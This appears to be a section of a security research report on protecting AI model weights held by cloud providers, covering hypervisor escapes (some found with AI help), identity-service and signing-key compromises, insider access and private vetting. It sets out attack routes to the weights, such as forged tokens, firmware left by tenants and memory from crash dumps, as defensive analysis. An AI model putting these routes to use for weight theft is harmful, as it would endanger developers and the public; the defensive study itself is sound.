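| Route to the weights | Does renting whole machines close it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Side channels in the processor | Yes | Every machine that holds a key needs the same treatment |
| Container escape by a neighbor | Yes | The developer must not run untrusted code there itself |
| Memory faults caused by a neighbor on the GPU | Yes | Nothing, while the developer is the only user |
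| Data left in accelerator memory | Only during the rental | Someone must clear the memory before the machine goes to another customer |
| Shared network fabric | No | Switches still carry other customers' traffic |
| Shared storage service | No | A permission check and encryption protect the file |
| Management controllers | No | They answer to the provider's management network |
| Firmware left by an earlier tenant | No | The developer must check it or get new machines |

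Even in the rows marked "yes", isolation depends on the provider keeping its promise. Amazon and Google told Hertogh and colleagues that their reserved hosts run the same hardware and software as their shared ones, and that the only difference is which virtual machines the provider places there. The developer's isolation therefore depends on the provider's placement software enforcing that rule. If the software fails to do so, or an attacker gains control of it, another customer's virtual machine can end up on the same chip.

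A reservation can also leave out machines that hold keys to the weights. Developers tend to reserve the expensive servers with accelerators in them, but they also need login systems, job schedulers and key servers, which are small programs that run cheaply in ordinary virtual machines. If the key to the weight file is on a shared host, an attacker can still reach it through a side channel, a method that works well for stealing keys. A reviewer should list every machine that ever holds a key or password for the weights and check that no other customer can run code on any of them.

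A developer's own users can also pose the risk that neighboring customers do. Many AI products run programs on a user's behalf, and Guo and Tomlinson note that AI agents commonly do this inside virtual environments. A user who gets a model to run code is in effect the developer's tenant. If that code runs on a host with access to the weights, the developer is again sharing a machine with outsiders, even though it rented the hardware to avoid doing so.

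The last four rows of the table are harder to deal with, and the experiments on L1TF Reloaded, VMScape and GPUHammer did not test any of them. A management controller is a small separate computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to restart or repair the server remotely, even when the operating system is not working. It can also install new firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. According to Guo and Tomlinson, past weaknesses in these controllers include leaked passwords and full remote access. Renting a whole server does not remove its controller from the provider's management network, so the security of that network is part of the question about the control plane.

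Renting out whole machines can increase the risk of firmware attacks. Some providers rent out bare metal, meaning a server without the provider's hypervisor. This is faster and removes one layer of shared software, but it may also give the customer access to the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list bare-metal rental as one of two ways an attack on startup firmware becomes feasible. Malicious firmware can survive wiping the operating system and replacing the disk, so a hostile customer could in principle rent a server, infect its firmware and return it for the next tenant to use.

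This attacker cannot easily choose who gets the server next, so the method is unreliable against a particular developer. It is more likely to succeed if the developer takes thousands of servers from a common pool. A cluster built new for one developer has no earlier tenants at first, but parts at this scale break daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so it will regularly need replacements. The contract should specify where spare machines come from, since they may have had earlier tenants. It should also require hardware that verifies the firmware before the server starts, which Guo and Tomlinson recommend as a defense against this kind of attack.

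The developer can do much to protect stored weights by encrypting them before upload and keeping the key outside the storage service, so that a flaw in the service exposes only an encrypted file. The network fabric is harder to protect because encrypting traffic between accelerators can slow down training. The provider can instead give the developer dedicated switches for the fast links, which is one of the more useful things to request in a shared region.

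### Whether AI changes the estimate

All of this assumes that escapes are rare and expensive to find. During 2026, AI systems began to find them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines in production. The program is written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, but the flaw still let a customer's virtual machine write into the host's memory. The model could use the flaw to crash the host but not to escape from the virtual machine.

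A working escape followed in October. Paulos Yibelo and his team at pwn.ai used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux code that handles network packets from virtual machines. They spent less than $700 on the model, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, and the search took three days, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. The researchers directed the AI's search and checked its results.

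The hosting company Vercel confirmed that the team had read host memory on its production systems. The researchers achieved a full takeover only on their own machines, where they had left out a protective layer that production systems are supposed to use. Amazon said its own virtual machine and container services were not affected. However, Vercel's sandbox service runs on bare-metal servers rented from Amazon, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. Two services on one provider's hardware can therefore have quite different exposure, depending on who runs the virtualization software.

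The $700 figure covers only the use of the model, not the researchers' time, and it describes a search that succeeded. Carlini and colleagues report that, in a different search, the single run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50. But they could not have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs together cost almost $20,000. Even so, RAND's OC3 attackers have up to $1 million for one operation and could afford many such searches.

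People also still find these flaws. In July 2026, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, an escape flaw that had been in Linux's virtualization code for 16 years, and Google paid him $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Januscape works only where customers can run one virtual machine inside another. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* describes a later flaw, involving the same feature, that exposed other customers' memory on AMD hosts. A developer rarely needs this feature on a machine that holds weights, and can ask the provider to switch it off. PwnEscape is harder to avoid this way because almost every virtual machine uses the network.

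Cheaper flaws probably change the estimate only a little for a top-priority state operation, since RAND already assumes that such attackers hold several unreported ones. They change it more for the criminals and ordinary state operations at OC3 and OC4, who might previously have been unable to get a hypervisor escape, so a shared host becomes harder to defend even at the lower levels. At SL5, the concern is more about RAND's eight independent layers. If several are software, and an AI system can find a flaw in each for a few thousand dollars, those layers add less protection than one would expect from their number. Cheaper software flaws don't weaken a hardware limit on outgoing data in the same way.

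Defenders have the same tools. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can find and fix flaws before releasing new code, but warn that the transition may be tumultuous. The weak point is the delay between writing a fix and installing it. Linux's developers accepted the fix for PwnEscape on October 8, but Ubuntu and SUSE, two widely used versions of Linux, were still preparing theirs at the end of the month. Providers then have to restart each host, which an operator in the middle of a training run lasting several weeks has a strong reason to postpone.

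Nobody outside the providers can tell whether escapes in large clouds are becoming more common. The Atlantic Council points out that providers do not disclose all the flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to publish the critical ones, but each company decides which flaws are critical. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for more in its contract, including notice of every isolation flaw found on its type of host and the date the provider fixed it.

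## Examining the shared control plane

Renting whole machines keeps other customers' code off them, but the provider's control plane still determines what those machines run and which files they can open. Tracing one ordinary request from start to finish shows where an attacker could use the control plane to get the weights.

### From a sign-in to a running machine

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to add one more server to the group that runs the company's model. The details differ between providers, but the request generally goes like this:

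1. The engineer signs in. The provider's identity service checks who it is and issues a token, a short message that names the engineer and expires after a set time. The service signs the token with a secret signing key, so that other systems can recognize it as genuine.
2. The engineer's software sends the request together with the token. The control plane checks the signature, then looks up whether the developer's access policy allows this person to start machines.
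3. The orchestration system, which assigns jobs to hardware, picks a free server from the developer's reserved pool.
4. The provider's tools switch the server on through its management controller, check or update its firmware, and install an operating system or a hypervisor.
5. The control plane gives the new machine an identity of its own, because the machine will have to fetch the weights with no person present.
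6. The machine requests the encrypted weight file and the key to it. The key service checks the machine's identity against the access policy and sends the key.
7. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them into its accelerators.

In an ordinary shared region, the provider runs the systems behind all of the first six steps. An attacker who controls any one of them may be able to get what the engineer got:

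| Provider system | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Identity service | Issue a token in the name of the developer's own administrator |
| Access policy | Add a new user or machine to those allowed to read the weights |
| Orchestration | Start a program on a machine that already has this permission |
| Key service | Send the file's key to a machine of the attacker's choice |
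| Software updates | Install a program that copies the weights on every host |
| Management controllers and firmware | Restart a server with altered startup software, which loads before the developer's defenses do |

An attacker rarely needs to compromise more than one of these systems, because the others, working as designed, then treat the attacker as authorized. If a forged token identifies the attacker as an administrator, the key service releases the key. Encrypting the stored file therefore gives little protection against this attack, since the attacker gets the key the same way the developer does.

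The management controllers are a separate way in. Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found ways to move from a controller into the server. In their reference design for an AI data center, the management zone also contains identity management, job scheduling and auditing, so an intruder there might also be able to alter the record of the intrusion.

An attacker who gets the key still has to send terabytes out of the building. If the limit on outgoing data is a setting in the control plane, the attacker can raise it. A hardware cap that nobody can adjust remotely would stay in force, so the developer should make sure the cap has no connection to the management network.

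### Why reserved machines leave the risk in place

A reservation determines which customer's jobs the control plane may place on which servers, but those servers still share the cloud's identity service, key service and source of updates. An attacker who controls these systems does not need to rent a neighboring machine. The size of the cluster does not protect it either, because one command can reach thousands of servers.

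A developer can run its own job scheduler and its own logins inside the cluster, so a forged provider token would not let an attacker sign in to the developer's software. But the provider's systems are underneath that software and can still reinstall a server, attach a copy of its disk to another machine, or change its firmware.

### The stolen signing key of 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains in detail how the group gained access. The board, a US government body with members from industry, investigated major security incidents. The board's sources linked the group to the Chinese state.

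The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. With it, they could make valid tokens and skip the sign-in. The key should not have worked on organizations' mailboxes, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, had a flaw in how it checked tokens. Together, the key and the flaw gave the attackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after an outage linked to the process.

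The group used this access selectively. It entered the accounts of 22 organizations and 503 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The earliest access Microsoft identified was on May 15, and the State Department noticed something odd on June 15, so the attackers had access for at least a month. Microsoft took another 11 days to realize that the attackers were making their own tokens.

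The theft of the key probably went unnoticed for much longer. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer, but by March 2024 it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its leading hypothesis involved a break-in during 2021, which would mean the theft went undetected for about two years.

The State Department caught the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alerts for them. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought these logs, and Microsoft could not supply past logs to customers who had not bought them. A developer that stores weights in a cloud needs an equivalent record of every read of the weight file, including reads by the provider's own staff and systems. The board recommended that providers give customers such logs for all their business data at no extra charge.

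The intrusion is evidence for only the first step in stealing weights. A group with state ties obtained a provider's signing key, and a stronger password would not have helped the victims. But the group took email, and nobody has shown that the key could have started a machine or unlocked encrypted storage. The board found that it could have opened some other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity system. Terabytes of outgoing data would also have been easier to notice than email. However, on a fast connection the transfer could finish in an afternoon, and nobody noticed this intrusion for a month.

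Other providers can fairly object that this was Microsoft's failure. The board called the intrusion preventable and found that competitors already had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged one has no matching entry. In Amazon's system, a signature authorizes one specific action, so a thief cannot reuse it for another. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, which keeps the loss of one pair from exposing the others.

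These designs make the incident weaker evidence against Google, Amazon and Oracle than against Microsoft. But the board relied on the companies' own briefings about the designs, and it recommended that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, check the major providers' practices every year and publish the results. The designs also mainly address stolen keys and tokens, and an attacker inside the identity service could still issue a token with a proper database entry.

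The board also suggested replacing keys automatically, for example once a month. This would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. Replacing keys would protect model weights less, because an attacker with a key that is still valid needs only a few hours to copy them.

### The missing check in Entra ID

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found an even more far-reaching flaw in Entra ID, the identity service that organizations use for Microsoft's cloud. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the two faults behind it. Microsoft's own services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of a customer's users, and an old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from.

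With a token from his own test account, Mollema could have acted as an administrator of almost any organization that used Entra ID. Such an administrator can grant itself access to everything the organization keeps in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The flaw is therefore more relevant to protecting weights than the Exchange intrusion was, because it opened a path from the identity service to machines and storage. A developer's sign-in rules would not have protected its weights in Azure, because those rules did not apply to actor tokens. A key held outside Azure might have helped.

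An intruder could have read an organization's directory without leaving a trace in its logs. Changes usually left an entry, but it attributed them to a real administrator. To steal weights, the intruder would probably have had to make a change, such as creating an account with access to the storage, which an attentive developer might have noticed.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Nobody is known to have used it in an attack, so its time to detection can't be measured in the usual way. But Practical 365 points out that it went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, a security program Microsoft announced in November 2023, which suggests the flaw existed for at least 20 months.

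Microsoft says its internal records showed no abuse, but this is only partly reassuring because its systems kept no log when they issued actor tokens. Mollema tested the individual steps only in accounts he was allowed to use and inferred the worldwide reach from how the system worked. Microsoft's quick fix and the severity it assigned suggest that it agreed with his conclusion.

The program may still have done a lot of good. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) wrote as a member of the board that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old technology. A large provider can make progress and still overlook one old interface, and one was enough here. Mollema says Microsoft has not disclosed how many of its services still use actor tokens.

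### Estimating how often this happens

Providers do not have to report every flaw in their control planes, so two publicly known cases of this kind at one provider in just over two years are not enough to support an estimate of about one a year.

Security flaws in ordinary software usually get a number in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Customers need the number to find out whether they have the faulty version and must update it. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked cloud providers to list all their flaws in the catalog, and gave the token-checking flaw in Exchange Online as an example. Two years later, the Atlantic Council found that providers still left out some flaws they could fix without customers having to act.

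The gap also affects the record of attacks. CISA keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have used, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026, but the Atlantic Council explains that a flaw without a CVE number cannot go on it. If a state broke into a control plane through a flaw that the provider then quietly repaired, neither catalog would list the flaw.

The number that outsiders see depends on three things:

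published flaws = actual flaws × share that someone finds and reports × share of those that become public

Two published cases imply about four actual flaws if half of all flaws become public, or about 40 if only one in 20 does. Nobody outside the providers knows which figure is closer. Google's cloud reward program paid researchers more than $3.5 million in about a year, according to the Atlantic Council, so outsiders regularly find flaws, but the total does not show how many were in the control plane.

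Comparisons between providers are just as unreliable. A provider that publishes more will look less secure than one that publishes little, and Microsoft's record is unusually detailed partly because a US government board investigated an intrusion there. The government dissolved that board in early 2025, so the next such intrusion may be less well documented. Researchers also have no systematic way to check whether a flaw in one cloud exists in the others.

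Even a published flaw can be easy to underestimate. Microsoft issued a CVE number for the Entra ID flaw on September 4, 2025, in a note The Stack called "bare-bones." Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything, which SecurityWeek argues disguised a far greater threat. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official entry, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. But the public learned how far the flaw reached only when Mollema published his account, 13 days after Microsoft's note.

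A provider could argue that publishing every flaw would help attackers. This is a serious concern for software that customers update themselves, because attackers can exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Brackett cites a Google Cloud report in which the average time between disclosure and attack was five days, down from 32. The concern is weaker for a flaw in the provider's own systems, because no vulnerable copies remain after the provider fixes it. The details could still help attackers find similar flaws elsewhere, which is a reason to delay publication until the provider has looked for them.

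An attacker targeting a site that aims at SL5 needs only one such flaw and can take years to find it. A developer therefore learns more by asking what the attacker could reach through that flaw than by asking how often such flaws occur.

### Dividing the cloud into regions

Providers often answer that a region is largely independent, so trouble in one does not spread to the others. This protects well against outages, but it helps against a forged token only if the region also has its own signing keys, which a separate location does not guarantee. Attackers used the key stolen from Microsoft to open mailboxes in several parts of the world.

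Microsoft's national clouds, which it runs separately from its public one, have their own signing keys. Mollema thinks his attack would probably not have crossed from the public cloud into them, though he had no access to test this. He thinks it would probably also have worked between customers within the same national cloud. Separate keys reduce the number of customers an attack like this can reach, but customers within the same cloud still share the risk.

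To test a regional division, the developer can ask the provider to create a token with the highest administrator rights in another region and try it on the region that holds the weights. The second region should reject the token. The provider should also list every signing key that region accepts, because an attacker could use a single forgotten key from 2016 to forge a valid token.

### Keeping the key outside the provider

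The developer can keep the master key for the weights in its own device, in a building the provider does not control. The provider's key service must send a request to this device before a machine can decrypt the weights. The developer gets its own log of every request and can refuse any of them.

This works only if the device can distinguish a proper request from a forged one. If it relies on the provider's control plane to identify the requester, a forged token will still get the key. It needs evidence from outside the control plane, such as hardware attestation or approval by the developer's staff. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions in AI data centers, and adding a machine that can read the weights seems to qualify. Frequent restarts would make human approval burdensome, so a developer might approve a batch of machines in advance.

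A running model also keeps its weights decrypted in memory. Withholding the key stops new machines from reading the file, but doesn't protect weights that are already decrypted. An attacker who controls the provider's updates or management controllers could take the weights from a running machine unless another protection prevents it.

Outside testers should get full control of the provider's identity and key services and request the key for a machine the developer has not approved. The developer's device should refuse and record the attempt. The developer should then disconnect the device and measure how long other machines can still decrypt the file with keys they have kept. If they can do so for days, withholding the key is of little use in an emergency.

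### Giving one customer its own control plane

A provider could install a separate copy of its management systems for one developer's cluster. A signing key stolen from the main cloud would not work there. An attacker also could not start from another customer's account, as Mollema could from his test account, because the cluster would have no other customers.

The second set would probably run the same software, with the same undiscovered flaws. It would also get updates from the same engineers, so an attacker who reached the system that produces those updates could reach both sets. It may also be watched less closely, because a provider has more people looking after the systems that serve all its customers. The developer can reduce the first two problems by holding each update until its own staff have reviewed it, but this delays urgent fixes.

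The cluster's separation from the main cloud should be tested. The provider should try the main cloud's most powerful credentials on the cluster, including those of its automated services, and every attempt should fail. It should then block all traffic from the main cloud and have its staff start a machine, replace a key and repair a server. Anything that stops working depends on the shared systems. Finally, the developer should pick several recent updates and trace each one to an approval by its own staff.

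### Running with the link cut

A cluster could also be designed to work without a connection to the provider's control plane. Providers already have reason to do this because customers want their machines to keep running during an outage. But a machine that keeps running may still carry out any command that arrives after the outage, so a test of this design has to cover security as well as reliability.

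The developer should test the cluster by cutting every link to the provider, including the easily overlooked separate network for the management controllers. The model should keep running, and commands from the provider's control plane, such as starting a job or changing a permission, should have no effect. When the links are restored, the cluster should not carry out commands queued during the outage. The test has to outlast every token, key and certificate on the cluster, since a system can run well for a day and then fail when its credentials expire.

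The developer's ability to cut the link is much less useful if the link is normally connected, because someone first has to notice the attack. In the Exchange case this took a month, far longer than it takes to copy the weights. At SL5, the link should therefore be off by default and staff should bring in updates after review, which in practice makes the cluster isolated. A developer aiming at SL3 could reasonably accept a connected control plane with narrow tokens, an externally held key and its own logs.

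## Limiting what the provider's staff can reach

A state that recruits one of the provider's staff, or gets its own agent hired, may not need a forged token or an unknown software flaw to reach the weights. Staff can get close to the weights by administering the control plane remotely, handling the developer's support requests, or working on the hardware, for example to replace broken parts. Each of these routes needs different controls.

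Engineers administer hosts remotely to restart them, install updates and investigate faults. Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Such an administrator could copy a virtual machine's memory, including any weights the host is loading. The provider can prevent this by removing the administrator login and allowing only fixed commands that never return customer data.

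When the developer reports a fault, the provider's support engineer may ask for log files or a crash dump, a copy of a machine's memory from the moment it failed. A dump from a host that was loading the model could contain part of the weights or a key to them. The developer can require its own approval for each support session and check every file before sending it.

Technicians who work directly on the hardware could steal a disk, attach a recording device to a cable, or plug into a server's management port. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but not the decrypted weights in a running machine's memory. The usual controls are escorts, cameras, inspection of everything that leaves the building, and a rule that nobody works alone.

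### Hosts with no operator login

AWS's Nitro System is the best-documented commercial design for keeping remote administrators out. It moves storage, networking and control of the host onto separate cards, which work independently of the main board's processors and memory. A security chip protects the firmware, and the hypervisor is kept small. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, and that even its most privileged staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which can read customer data.

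AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review this design. Redford and Kuan (2023) report the results in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. They concluded that the design supported all seven claims they examined, including the claim that there is no login. To issue a command, an operator needs a token that covers only certain machines and soon expires, and the host itself checks the operator's permission before acting. There is no emergency procedure for bypassing these protections.

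A quota also limits how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan liken the damage from a malicious operator to a small hardware failure. This comparison suits outages better than theft, because a two-terabyte model can fit on a few hosts and a thief needs only one copy. For weights, a more important protection than the quota is that no command can read customer data.

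Redford and Kuan based their review on interviews with Nitro's engineers and documents from AWS, without hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or physical security, and they could not confirm that AWS had built the system it described. Their review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to lock out its own staff, but weak evidence about whether a skilled attacker could find weaknesses in the finished product.

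Customers can also weaken the protection by using unencrypted storage volumes. AWS still offers these, and the claim about stored data does not cover them, so a developer should check that all its volumes are encrypted.

Some faults are harder to repair because AWS staff cannot log in to production hosts. When AWS cannot diagnose a problem there, it works with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. A developer should use random numbers in place of its weights on that hardware, since hardware and driver faults rarely depend on the weights' values.

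A later NCC Group review covered Amazon's managed container service, which Anthropic has used. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* reports that the reviewers found no architectural gaps that would directly compromise the company's claims about the service. One claim is that several people must approve any change to the commands AWS staff use. Without this requirement, a single engineer could add a command that reads customer data.

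That review's claims mostly concern the machines that manage the containers. The weights are on the worker machines, which the customer usually has to configure securely. Unless customers have switched on audit logs for the cluster's management interface, they can't see what AWS staff do through it.

AWS has since tried to prove part of Nitro correct mathematically. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS's proofs show that no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data while the hypervisor starts, runs or shuts down the machine. The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler (which translates the code for the processor) work correctly. They go further than a design review because they cover the code itself. But they apply only to hosts with Amazon's Graviton5 processors,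 so a developer should ask whether its accelerator hosts are included.

| Protection | Evidence for it | What outsiders have not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot log in to Nitro hosts or read customer data through their commands | NCC Group's design review | That the finished system matches the design |
| The hypervisor isolates customers' memory on Graviton5 hosts | AWS's own mathematical proofs | The code and proofs, which AWS plans to open to outside inspection |
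| Staff cannot log in to the container service's management machines | NCC Group's architecture review | The security of the customer's worker machines |
| Technicians cannot take data from Nitro hardware | AWS's physical security | NCC Group left physical security out of its Nitro review |
| AWS designs its systems to prevent unauthorized staff access | AWS's customer agreement | Whether AWS keeps the promise in every case |

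The customer agreement may entitle a developer to compensation if AWS breaks it, but that would not recover stolen weights. A developer aiming for SL5 should therefore ask for a technical control to back up any contractual promise, and should not count the promise itself as one of RAND's eight security layers.

### Approvals and two-person rules

Some providers, including Microsoft with Customer Lockbox and Google with Access Approval, let customers accept or refuse each request from a support engineer who needs to see their data. Microsoft exempts some emergencies from this procedure. Customer approval protects against a curious or careless engineer, but it does little against someone who can get at the data without using the support system.

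Approval also gives less protection when the approver doesn't know exactly what the provider's staff will do. A request to "investigate a storage fault" could cover anything from reading an error code to copying a disk. The developer should ask for the exact commands in advance and have one of its own employees watch the session, with the ability to end it.

A two-person rule requires two people to take part in a sensitive action. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 requires this for critical operations on the weights and recommends enforcing it technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. At least one of the two must hold the highest internal clearance. NIST, whose control the standard builds on, suggests rotating the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

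A two-person rule is weaker if both people have the same boss. A provider's executive could order two technicians to open a server and tell them that the customer had agreed. If the provider supplies one person and the developer the other, that executive can command only one of them. This arrangement would be awkward in an ordinary region, where the developer has no staff in the building, but it is much easier in a dedicated hall because the developer needs to staff only one place.

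### Whether private vetting is enough

RAND groups insiders with criminals in OC3 because defending against both takes similar investment. However, a state that recruits an employee can supply money, training and technical help, and the employee then becomes part of an OC5 operation. In its SL4 benchmark, RAND adds occasional integrity tests of employees.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the trade-off between security and access with the narrow software interfaces from its SL3 benchmark. These help limit what researchers and administrators can reach, but not what technicians can reach by handling the hardware directly.

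The SL5 draft tries to reproduce a government security clearance by private means. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the US government's background questionnaire, and the company rescreens them at least every 18 months. For the two highest tiers, the company also interviews employees and their references. Employees must report foreign contacts from the third tier up, give notice of travel from the fourth, and accept restrictions on later jobs at the fifth. The draft also assigns these tiers to outside developers, so the same rules could apply to a cloud provider's engineers.

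Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can be enough for SL5. A company can use only the records the law lets it see and what applicants and references choose to say. US government investigators can also check intelligence and law enforcement files. Some agencies use polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from using. Lying on the official form is also a crime. The intelligence files probably add the most, since they may hold the only record of an applicant's contact with a foreign intelligence service.

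A developer cannot obtain clearances for its staff on its own, because the government grants them for classified work and a commercial model's weights are not normally classified. The draft mentions classified contracts, information sharing and new legal powers as possible ways to get them. Clearances also generally require US citizenship, which would exclude many engineers. A cloud provider that already runs classified systems for the government has cleared staff and experience in managing them, so it may be better placed than an AI developer to staff an SL5 site.

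Security clearances have also failed to stop insiders from taking data. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor working as a system administrator when he copied large numbers of files from the National Security Agency. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

Private vetting is probably enough for SL3 if the company also monitors its staff and limits their access. It looks too weak for SL5, where the attacker can spend years preparing an applicant or pressuring an existing employee. A government clearance would help most with such an applicant and less with someone recruited after the clearance investigation, so an SL5 site still has to prevent any one cleared person from taking the weights alone.

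### The dispute over Anthropic's promises

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy by keeping weights with cloud providers. The policy ties security measures to a model's capabilities. Habryka's argument concerned version 2.2, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

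Under that version, certain models had to meet ASL-3, a standard on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attempts at theft by several groups, including "corporate espionage teams" and its own employees. The commitment excluded state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic, so the standard fell short of SL5. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights".

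Habryka's argument goes as follows:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models in many regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centers.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a corporate espionage team to take a copy. The team could alter access logs or redirect the setup of a new machine.
3. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the weights from a running machine.
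4. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, so Anthropic is not keeping it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 14 policy update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

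Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also said the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. His main worry about models at this level was individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought protection against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

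Much of the disagreement was about the word "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors, and said the people he consulted agreed. Karnofsky cited CISA's definition of insider threats to support a broader reading that includes people at partner companies. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights.

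Habryka counted everyone who could access a machine that processes the weights, while Karnofsky counted those with permission to access the weights. The policy's wording matches Habryka's count. Karnofsky said he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way and that he would push for a clearer version.

Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger, because few readers would expect a promise about corporate espionage to exclude a partner's staff, especially since Google also competes with Anthropic. Karnofsky's narrower definition does not fully defend the policy. Under it, a technician who can open the server but has no permission to read the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover a theft by that technician on a rival's behalf.

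The factual part of Habryka's case is weaker. A provider can offer a model in one region and process the requests in another, so a model's availability in a region does not prove that its weights are there. Habryka also had not inspected the machines, and inferred that they were weak because hardware is generally difficult to protect against someone who controls the building. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorized access would find the weights quite difficult to extract, but said he was not confident of this.

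A developer that wants SL5 has to include the provider's technicians, administrators and executives in its threat model. Fear of scandal might deter a commercial rival, but the risk to the provider's reputation does not deter a state that has recruited one of the provider's executives.

### Counting the people

Providers do not publish how many employees can reach a given customer's machines, so the following example uses invented but plausible numbers. It compares an ordinary region, the same region without operator logins, and an isolated site that follows the SL5 draft.

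The region has three data centers, and each always has ten people on duty who can reach the servers. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five employees, so these positions require 3 × 10 × 5 = 150 people. Another 400 engineers can administer the hosts remotely, and 50 support engineers handle the developer's cases.

The isolated site always has two cleared people on duty and four more for repairs and escorts. Keeping each of these six positions filled at all times takes five people, or 30 in total. Fifteen administrators work on its internal network. Outside technicians enter only with an escort and are not counted.

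| Kind of access | Ordinary region | Region with no operator login | Isolated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote administration | 400 | 0 | 15 |
| Support sessions | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands on the hardware | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Total | 600 | 150 | 45 |

The middle column assumes that the no-login design works the way AWS says Nitro does, and that the developer never sends memory contents to support. No column includes the people who write the provider's software, who could still put something harmful into an update.

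On these numbers, removing the login cuts the total by three-quarters, and everyone who remains can touch the hardware. The total also depends heavily on how many regions hold the weights. If the same remote staff served ten ordinary regions, the total would be 10 × 150 + 450 = 1,950 people, close to Habryka's lower estimate. The number for an isolated site is low partly because it is only one site.

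Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of agreeing to steal the weights for a state. The chance that at least one person agrees is then about 6% in the ordinary region, 1.5% in the region with no login and 0.45% at the isolated site. The isolated site has 990 possible pairs of people, so if the theft needs two people who each agree independently, the chance there falls to about one in 100,000.

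That last figure is far too optimistic for an OC5 attacker, because recruitments are not independent. A state that has recruited one custodian can ask that person which colleagues are in debt, or have them recommend a second agent for the next vacancy.

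## Testing whether encryption in use can replace separation

A machine has to decrypt model weights to use them, so technicians, administrators and intruders can all take the weights while it is running. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but it is not yet practical at the scale and speed AI models need, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Confidential computing is a compromise available now, in which the chips still decrypt the weights, but only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.

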